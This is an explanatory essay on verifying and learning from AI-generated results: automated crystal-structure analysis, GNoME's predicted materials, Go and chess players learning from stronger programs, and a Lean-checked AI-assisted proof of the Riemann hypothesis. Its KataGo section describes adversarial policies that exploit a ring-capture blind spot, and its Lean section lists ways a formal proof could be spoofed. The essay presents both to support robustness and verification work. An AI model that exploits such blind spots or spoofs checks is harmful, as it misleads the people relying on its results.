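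The program that fitted the X-ray patterns was trained on eight measurements of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and tested on three mixtures of two other compounds. Its developers rewarded it for reducing the mismatch between the computed and measured curves, but not for looking for other explanations. A missing peak, such as the one at 21.1 degrees, may hardly affect the overall mismatch, yet a chemist can find it decisive in judging whether a structure is correct. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that no score of this kind is enough to show that a structure is correct.

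The automatic verdict also determined what the lab did next. If the software wrongly reported that a target was missing, the lab would usually try another recipe and might correct the error, but if it wrongly reported that the target was present, the lab stopped. Suppose the software wrongly reports the target in 5% of samples that do not contain it. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target, so if the errors were independent, a target that never formed would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of being reported as made. If the software instead misidentifies the disordered version of a compound as the ordered one every time, the lab will stop at the first such sample and never discover the mistake.

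The lab also kept a record of 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients and used it to rule out recipes without trying them. This saved a great deal of work, but if the record misidentified a product, the lab could make bad decisions about later recipes. Leeman and colleagues dispute the identification of KMn₃O₆ and Ba₂ZrSnO₆, which both appear in the record as reaction products. It is unknown whether either entry led the lab to reject a good recipe.

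A person who checks the raw measurements can interrupt this process. People checked the A-Lab's measurements thoroughly only after the results were public.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

On the day the A-Lab paper appeared, *Nature* also published a paper from Google DeepMind, which had used an AI system called GNoME to predict 2.2 million crystal structures more stable than any known combination of compounds with the same elements. DeepMind listed nearly 400,000 of them as the most stable and described the result as an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity. The A-Lab team had used DeepMind's data to cross-check its choice of targets.

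Part of the argument that followed was about the word "discovery". In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi that for her, discovery includes making the material and validating it. By that standard, GNoME's output is a backlog of unconfirmed results. At the A-Lab's rate of about two compounds a day, making 400,000 would take about 500 years, not counting the time needed to check the products.

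The other part was about disorder, which Leeman and colleagues say the GNoME paper does not mention. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) estimates that 80% to 84% of GNoME's compounds would be disordered in practice, compared with 25% to 31% of those in the Materials Project. These figures are themselves predictions from a machine-learning model that learned from real compounds which combinations of elements tend to be disordered. Most of GNoME's compounds contain four or five elements, and the more elements a crystal has, the more likely two of them can swap places.

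Atomic sizes also suggest that many of GNoME's predicted compounds could be disordered. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified 45,195 four-element GNoME structures that contain at least three metals and that its own model judged possible to make. In 39,067 of them, or 86%, at least two of the metals have atomic radii within 15% of each other, close enough that they might mix. Only 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists had already made contain three or more metals, compared with 81% of those the model selected from GNoME. GNoME seems to have searched most heavily among the kinds of compounds for which its assumption of perfect order is least reliable.

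A disordered material can still be new and useful. If 80% to 84% of the 400,000 were disordered, about 64,000 to 80,000 ordered ones would remain, a large number compared with the roughly 200,000 entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals. GNoME's developers also reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, and Leeman and colleagues agree that it is a real success when chemists later make something that a program predicted from older data. But 736 is about 0.2% of 400,000, and somebody had already chosen to make those structures, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

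The same confusion has since arisen at another company. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI system that designs crystals with requested properties, proposed a tantalum chromium oxide. Its developers had the compound made, but the product was disordered. According to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a re-analysis found that the product belonged to a known family of compounds, including one that chemists had described in 1972.

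### Checking in newer laboratories

The A-Lab's group has since changed how it reads X-ray patterns. Yuxing Fei, who had helped develop the original fitting program, is also on the team behind its newer one, Dara. In *Dara*, Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) note that several mixtures can often explain one pattern. The program therefore searches through combinations of up to five known compounds, fits each promising one, and lists all those that match well. For example, if the lab was trying to make a mixed oxide, Dara can compare that explanation with a mixture of two simpler oxides. When the X-ray pattern isn't enough to tell the explanations apart, the program leaves the choice to an expert or to another kind of measurement.

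This deals directly with the failure to consider rival explanations but does less about disorder. Dara reports compounds with almost identical patterns as a group, including those that differ only slightly in how their atoms are ordered. Fei and colleagues say that working out which atoms share a position still requires expert knowledge. A chemist using Dara would at least see that the question was open, which the A-Lab's 2023 software did not make clear.

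Other groups have built similar safeguards. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes a system in which a neural network only proposes compounds, and a full physical fit must then verify them. The software from Yamazaki and colleagues can be used earlier, to remove targets with known disordered versions before a robot works on them. The group also found that AI systems that account for a crystal's symmetry are two to four times less likely to propose such targets.

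People have also kept a larger role in the work. A newer version of the A-Lab handles powders that air would spoil, and *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes the lab's analysis as "semi-automated". In a project on battery materials that conduct lithium ions, the lab combines X-ray diffraction with electrical measurements. The electrical measurements test whether a powder conducts as intended, which matters to a battery designer whether or not the compound is new. Other researchers have chosen to make fewer materials and examine them more closely. Dairaghi describes a team led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute that selected six targets from a long list of AI predictions and reported one new crystal.

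## Go and chess: what people learned from stronger programs

Go and chess offer a clearer test than chemistry of whether people can learn from a machine that has surpassed them. Nobody disputes who won a game, whereas chemists could argue for two years about what the A-Lab had made.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They compete to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. One of its neural networks had learned from human games which moves looked promising, and then improved by playing against itself. Another had learned from self-play games to estimate who was likely to win, and a search program used both networks to explore possible sequences of moves. Self-play reinforces winning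 moves, including ones a person would never play. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the program's 37th move in the second game surprised nearly all the commentators, and that the engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo that had itself won every game against leading professionals. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess.

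The best Go programs are now much stronger than the best human players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, and gives 3,900 as a level no human has passed. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

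### Professional Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021 to find out whether players had improved. The scores cover only the first 60 moves of each game and come from KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The score is 100% minus the difference, so if KataGo's move gives a 54% chance and the professional's gives 51%, the professional scores 97%.

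The quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and similar programs became freely available. The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points of win probability per move. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues that the same data show a minimal effect. But each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gain adds up to about 18 points. By KataGo's estimates, a professional at the new standard would finish the opening with about a 68% chance of beating one at the old standard. The practical advantage is probably smaller, because people are worse than KataGo at turning a lead into a win.

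Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. This move should come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 and 2017 it began to come sooner. Before then, these new moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points worse.

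The study's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, though Shin and colleagues leave open whether it did. Any direct effect must have been small, because each game has at most one novel move, and the extra gain on one move in 60 adds less than 0.01 points to the average.

Professionals evidently learned something they could apply in new positions, beyond memorizing the program's moves. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. Quality improved between moves 21 and 50 as well, although 99% of games have departed from all earlier sequences by move 21. It also improved in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Players may have absorbed the program's habits without being able to say why those habits work.

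A comparison of the years before and after 2016 cannot rule out the effects of other changes in professional Go. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army improved. The review also reports another team's finding that younger players gained considerably more than older ones and that the improvement levelled off in less than two years.

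Some of the change in style began earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. In professional games, this dependence stayed about the same from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and settled at a higher level than before. They link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were weaker than professionals, so something else may have started it. People now play positions more like the ones programs play, but the study found that they make errors more often as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates stay low.

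### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go professionals mostly had to work out the purpose of the programs' moves for themselves. In chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to some of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, of the same length. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results shows how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for weights such that, at every step *t*,

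*v* · *z*ₜ (preferred line) > *v* · *z*ₜ (inferior line),

where *z*ₜ stands for the activations at that step. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights may satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set irrelevant weights to zero. They searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. That favoured ideas the program had acquired late in its training.

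Schut and colleagues then tested which of the resulting concepts could be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same weights picked out AlphaZero's plan. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, and kept the concept only if the student learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

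Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns of activation found in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns found in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reconstructed it better, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. The novelty test is indirect, because it compares the concepts with games people have played, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games.

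Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or explained them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
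|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White could profitably sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

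All four players improved, but four people and about 100 answers are very little evidence. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. This error seems too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average would have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, the gain would probably not be due to chance alone.

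A larger problem is that the study had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so some of the gain might have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. They also acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted players to look for strange moves in general. When they taught the student network, they controlled for something similar by training it on random positions for comparison. Giving some grandmasters random AlphaZero positions to study would have been an equally useful check.

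Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, it is unclear what they understood. Schut and colleagues admit that what the puzzles for one concept have in common may not be obvious. The grandmasters could apply some of what they had seen to new positions, which is part of having an explanation, but nobody could state the principle with confidence.

### A flaw that strong play had hidden

In the Go study, Shin and colleagues could use KataGo to evaluate professionals' play because it is far stronger than the professionals. But KataGo had a serious weakness that people did not discover until years after programs had surpassed human players.

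In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, so they blocked that trick and trained a new attacker. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting well above human strength. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

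Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Much weaker players may also be able to do it. A post in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a 2023 discussion on a Go forum, mentions a report that a player ranked 5 kyu, a mid-level amateur, succeeded.

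KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it to practise and analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. People who study with KataGo look mostly at positions that arise from good play, and the ring attack begins with moves that would lose against a competent human, so they were unlikely to come across it. KataGo had learned by playing against copies of itself, and nothing in that training encouraged such moves. Its record of winning nearly every game was good evidence that it could beat opponents who were trying to play well, but those games included very few positions of this kind.

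The flaw probably has little effect on the scores Shin and colleagues calculated, because professionals seldom build such rings in the first 60 moves. It matters more to someone who assumes that a program this strong judges every position well.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to the program's training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table gives the results of ring attacks trained against each defended program. "Search" is the number of steps of look-ahead the program ran before each move, and more search usually makes it harder to beat.

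| Defended program | Search per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat, but none removed the flaw. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that the programs learned to resist the particular rings they had trained on but failed against rings of a slightly different size or shape. People find these variations much alike and about equally easy to defend against. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so later ones may be more resistant.

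Amateurs can therefore describe the flaw, exploit it and avoid it in their own play, but researchers still do not fully know why the programs have it. Wu suggested that KataGo's type of network evaluates a group's safety one small area after another, which might fail on a large ring. The new program in the last row of the table tested that idea by using a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that training by self-play causes the flaw, but they have not shown this.

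### Why games favour the learner

People who learn from Go and chess programs have unusual advantages. The rules are fixed, so a lesson does not go out of date because the game has changed. Learners get feedback quickly, since a game ends in a clear result within hours and KataGo can grade any move in seconds. They can also practice almost without limit, returning to the same position to try another move and see how the program replies.

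Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, has used these advantages about as fully as anyone can. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (Yangcheng Evening News 羊城晚报, 2026) reports that he studies with AI for more than ten hours a day and that 37.5% of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo. He started each with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game and said afterwards that KataGo's early play had made all his preparation useless within two moves.

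He won the other two games. Guancha (观察者网), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that few people in the Go world had expected this, because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who received the same handicap. Three games are too few to measure his strength precisely, and he needed both the extra stones and the extra time. In the deciding game, he planned to avoid fights and protect his starting lead.

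## Machine-written mathematics: proofs checked before anyone can explain them

Mathematicians can settle whether a formal proof is correct almost as decisively as Go players can settle who won, but they can do so without learning why the theorem is true. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, and nobody, including him, could fully explain the proof.

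### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians had argued about a milder case 50 years earlier. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving the same colour to two regions that share a border. They listed nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions and showed, mostly by hand, that a smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of them. In more than 1,000 hours of calculation, the computer then ruled this out by showing that, for each arrangement, a four-colouring of a slightly smaller map would always lead to one for the whole map, so no map needs a fifth colour.

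Nobody could check the computer's part of the four-colour proof by reading it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on empirical evidence, much as physicists do, because they had to trust that the machine had worked properly. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that reading through a proof is only one way to check it. His side gained some support in 1981, when a German student found a significant error in the part done by hand. Appel and Haken later corrected the error. The mathematician William Thurston suggested in 1994 that the controversy arose because mathematicians still wanted to understand why four colours were enough, and had little to do with doubts about correctness.

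A second team cut the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. This work removed the doubts, but for more than 40 years after 1976, nobody found a proof that a person could check unaided.

Long proofs are hard for human referees to check even when people write them. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. After several years, a journal's panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales then organized a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014.

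### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its users have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions of standard mathematical objects and proofs of many known theorems. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a new proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Neither running this check nor relying on its result requires mathematical insight.

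A successful check can still mislead. Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies them as criteria.

The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians intend it to mean. Of the criteria, this one depends most on human judgement, because no program can determine what people intended. The statement was in Mathlib before the proof appeared, and experts in number theory had examined it carefully. It says that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. A mathematician can read that in a minute, although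 she also has to trust the library's definition of the zeta function.

The code has to compile, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.

The proof also has to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. Authors can define their own terms in Lean, so someone could define a false "zeta function" that never equals zero and prove the hypothesis for it in a few lines. To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent programs confirmed that the proof's final theorem matched that statement exactly. The copy of Mathlib also had to be genuine. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 8,322 of its compiled files were identical to the official ones.

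Finally, the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, examined an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden code. Two come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent. Another check listed the assumptions the proof depends on and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets an author leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of an argument, and the list would have shown any such gap.

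These checks are far more independent of the system that produced the result than the A-Lab's were. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did use Claude Code to check the Riemann proof, and this programming tool comes from the company whose model had helped write the proof. But the tool only ran the checkers, and many other people repeated the main steps.

### The Riemann hypothesis, proved on a Friday

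In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which for some numbers *s* is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and which mathematicians extend to almost all other complex numbers. The places where the function equals zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates the count by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error cannot grow much faster than the square root of the number being counted up to, which for a trillion is a million.

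On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He had found the proof with Claude in about six weeks. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among groups such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

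Alpöge contributed the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, but he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end. He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. He said he was releasing a complete argument before he had mastered the area around it, and that he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

The first check took hours. Sutherland finished compiling the code shortly before noon, and by that evening two independent kernels had accepted the full proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, writing that they had "full confidence" in it. By comparison, checking the A-Lab's 43 compounds had taken more than two years. Hales had needed about a decade to formalize his proof, but Alpöge and Claude had produced the formal version themselves, so nobody had to formalize it before checking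 could start.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that day that nobody yet understood the many steps in the proof. A few days later, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second manuscript, a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Masullo had written it without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months. It was a draft, and Vakil had planned to wait a year before announcing it. About eight hours after posting it, he added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. Mathematicians therefore had no proof that they could both read and rely on, because Masullo's might be wrong and the correct one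 could be checked by computer but not read.

### How long was the written version?

Alpöge joked in a footnote that Claude's written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and said he was releasing only the Lean code because the written version was unreadable. Newspapers repeated the number. Three days later he apologized and said it was a joke.

Accounts of what Alpöge meant differ. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source for that figure. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), Alpöge explained that he had not invented the pages, but that such a long-winded text was never suitable as a proof for people to read. On this account, the joke was producing so many pages at all. The 250,000 figure therefore has better support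 than the 60,000, but neither measures how long the argument needs to be.

The text was a poor guide to the proof. Its first theorem began with an explanation that a real number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½. *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alpöge conceded the Lean code was full of rubbish but stood by the result. Redundant steps do not make a formal proof less correct, but they make it much harder for a person to find the steps that matter.

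### Attempts to explain it

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide posted within hours of the release, divides the proof into three parts.

The hardest part concerns a weighted sum over the prime numbers up to *x*. The proof shows that, over certain very long ranges of *x*, this sum never rises much above the square root of *x*. One such range might run from a trillion to a million trillion, and there are more beyond any given number. The proof gives only an upper bound, so the sum could still fall far below zero.

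The next part uses this bound to show that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above ½. A zero with a real part of 0.6, for example, would force the sum to rise again and again to roughly *x*^0.6. At a trillion, that is about 16 million, compared with a square root of one million, and the gap widens as *x* grows. The bound rules out such growth, and the same argument applies to any real part above ½. The last part uses a known symmetry. Apart from the zeros at the negative even integers, any zero with a real part below ½ would have a mirror image above ½, so there are none of these either.

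Specialists already understood the kind of reasoning in the second and third parts. The new mathematics is mostly in the first, where the proof applies an operation called a theta lift about √*x* times in a row. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain strengthens the bound a little. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain that long. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio judged that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so a reader would need to know several specialities to follow all of it.

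In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his attempt at a fuller account, a guide to the proof for the ordinary zeta function that he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. The first version, of 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, released a day later, had 265. The second version derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It leaves the main inequality unproved, reducing it to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright.

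The Lean proof is complete without the 13 hypotheses, so they do not cast doubt on the theorem. They mark where the readable account stops, at the arithmetic that produces the bound. The online outline stops in roughly the same place. Reducing an obscure inequality to 13 statements that a number theorist can recognize is still progress, because different people can now work on different statements.

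On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading the original would take almost 600 days and the compact edition less than three, though nobody could understand either at that speed. Most of the original length was evidently padding. Within five days, a proof that had looked impossible for any person to survey was merely very long. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted the new version.

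| Version | Available by | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | about 17 million lines | Fully checked |
| Rubinstein's guide, first version | 21 November | 164 pages | Working draft |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | Rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Shortened Lean proof, compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Fully checked |
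| Shortened Lean proof, readable edition | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | Checked by Sutherland |
| Account written with Gemini | 30 November | 43 pages | No mathematician had reviewed it |

For the last entry, *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* (Lausson, 2026) reports that a Google employee had posted an account of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The machine-checked versions in the table were in Lean, and the versions in ordinary prose were incomplete or unreviewed. A mistake in the 43-page account would not affect the theorem, but it could mislead readers about why the theorem is true.

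Torres describes an example of this danger. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and released both a written proof and a Lean proof. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two did not correspond. The Lean check covered only the formal proof, so it was no evidence that the written one was right. Anyone reading an AI-written explanation of a checked proof therefore has to check the explanation separately, and Lean offers little help with that.

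By the start of December, mathematicians had begun to explain the proof in more familiar ways. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist there, talk about the proof. Alpöge expects it to become far simpler. He suspects that number theory lacks a definition that would make the argument short. If he is right, explaining the proof would require inventing new mathematics as well as tidying what already exists.

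### OpenAI's 377 results and one counterexample

The Riemann hypothesis attracted so much attention that many experts dropped other work to study it. Few results are likely to get that much attention. According to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's reporting, OpenAI had released 377 AI-generated results at once in October, most of them produced from a single prompt. Alpöge had spent weeks directing Claude and could at least describe the plan of his proof. When a system produces a proof from one prompt, there may be no one who can describe even its plan.

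Confirmation had also fallen behind. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the more demanding checks on many of the October results. This backlog should be fairly easy to clear where Lean proofs exist, because the checks need computer time more than expert attention. McBurnett, for instance, downloaded all the formal proofs OpenAI had provided and tested whether they were internally consistent, though he said he had not understood any of them. Explaining the results takes much more expert time. If an expert needed a month for each result, explaining the whole release would take 31 years of one person's work, and the experts would have to come from many different fields.

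Mathematicians were better placed to explain a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles "digested" the counterexample in July 2026. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns rules that use polynomials to move points around. For example, one rule sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial rule undoes it by sending (*u*, *v*) back to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks small areas, and for the first rule it equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial rule's determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial rule can undo it.

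A counterexample to this is a particular list of polynomials. To confirm it, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and find two different points that the rule sends to the same place, since no rule could then send that place back to both. The more interesting work remains, such as finding out where the polynomials come from and whether there are others like them, but a person can begin it with the polynomials written out in full, knowing that the counterexample is correct.

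People were well placed to understand this counterexample because it is a definite object they can examine and because one of the world's leading mathematicians chose to spend time on it. The October release did not have comparable volunteers to study it.

### Tao's five stages

Tao described the general problem before the Riemann proof appeared. His August essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible. He keeps revising the goal as he finds ways people could meet it without helping mathematics. He ends up with five stages and predicts that work will pile up between each stage and the next unless mathematicians change their habits.

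| Stage | Backlog Tao expects before the next stage | The Riemann proof at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| Generation: someone finds a proof | Proofs nobody has verified | Complete |
| Verification: someone establishes that it is correct | Verified proofs with no readable account | Complete after a day |
| Exposition: someone writes it so that others can follow | Readable papers waiting for volunteer referees | Partial drafts |
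| Acceptance: other mathematicians digest the proof and use it | Published proofs nobody has worked into the general theory | Early lectures and discussion |
| Canonical form: the proof takes its place in textbooks | None | Not begun |

More computers and better translation into Lean can reduce one of Tao's first two backlogs, unverified proofs, but they increase the other, verified proofs that nobody can read. Tao wrote in August that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

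A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had already received dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to judge. Such proofs have become cheap to produce. In a controlled test that Tao describes, seven of ten unpublished research problems received an acceptable solution from at least one of four AI systems. The cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

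AI may also take over much of the exposition, and Tao expects its writing to improve. At present, he finds that AI-written proofs explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly, as the text with the theorem about ½ did. He also sees a less obvious risk that a program that polishes a paper can make it easier to read but harder to learn from. When people write proofs, their apologies, changes of notation and unusually careful passages show where they struggled, and polishing can remove these signs. Tao recalls that working through a difficult paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain as a young man helped him understand how Bourgain thought.

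That may be partly a matter of taste, and a clear account would surely help most readers more than a confusing one. Tao's argument about acceptance is stronger, because even an author who writes well cannot make other people absorb her result and use it in their own work. The Clay Mathematics Institute applies a similar standard to its $1 million prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. 自由時報 reports that a solution must have been in print for at least two years and have won general acceptance among mathematicians.

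Tao wants mathematicians to respond by giving less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs. Referees now get little recognition, although their attention is becoming the scarcest resource in the process. He would let AI tools screen out incoherent or inadequately checked papers, but he does not think they can replace human referees.

### Is an unexplained proof an achievement?

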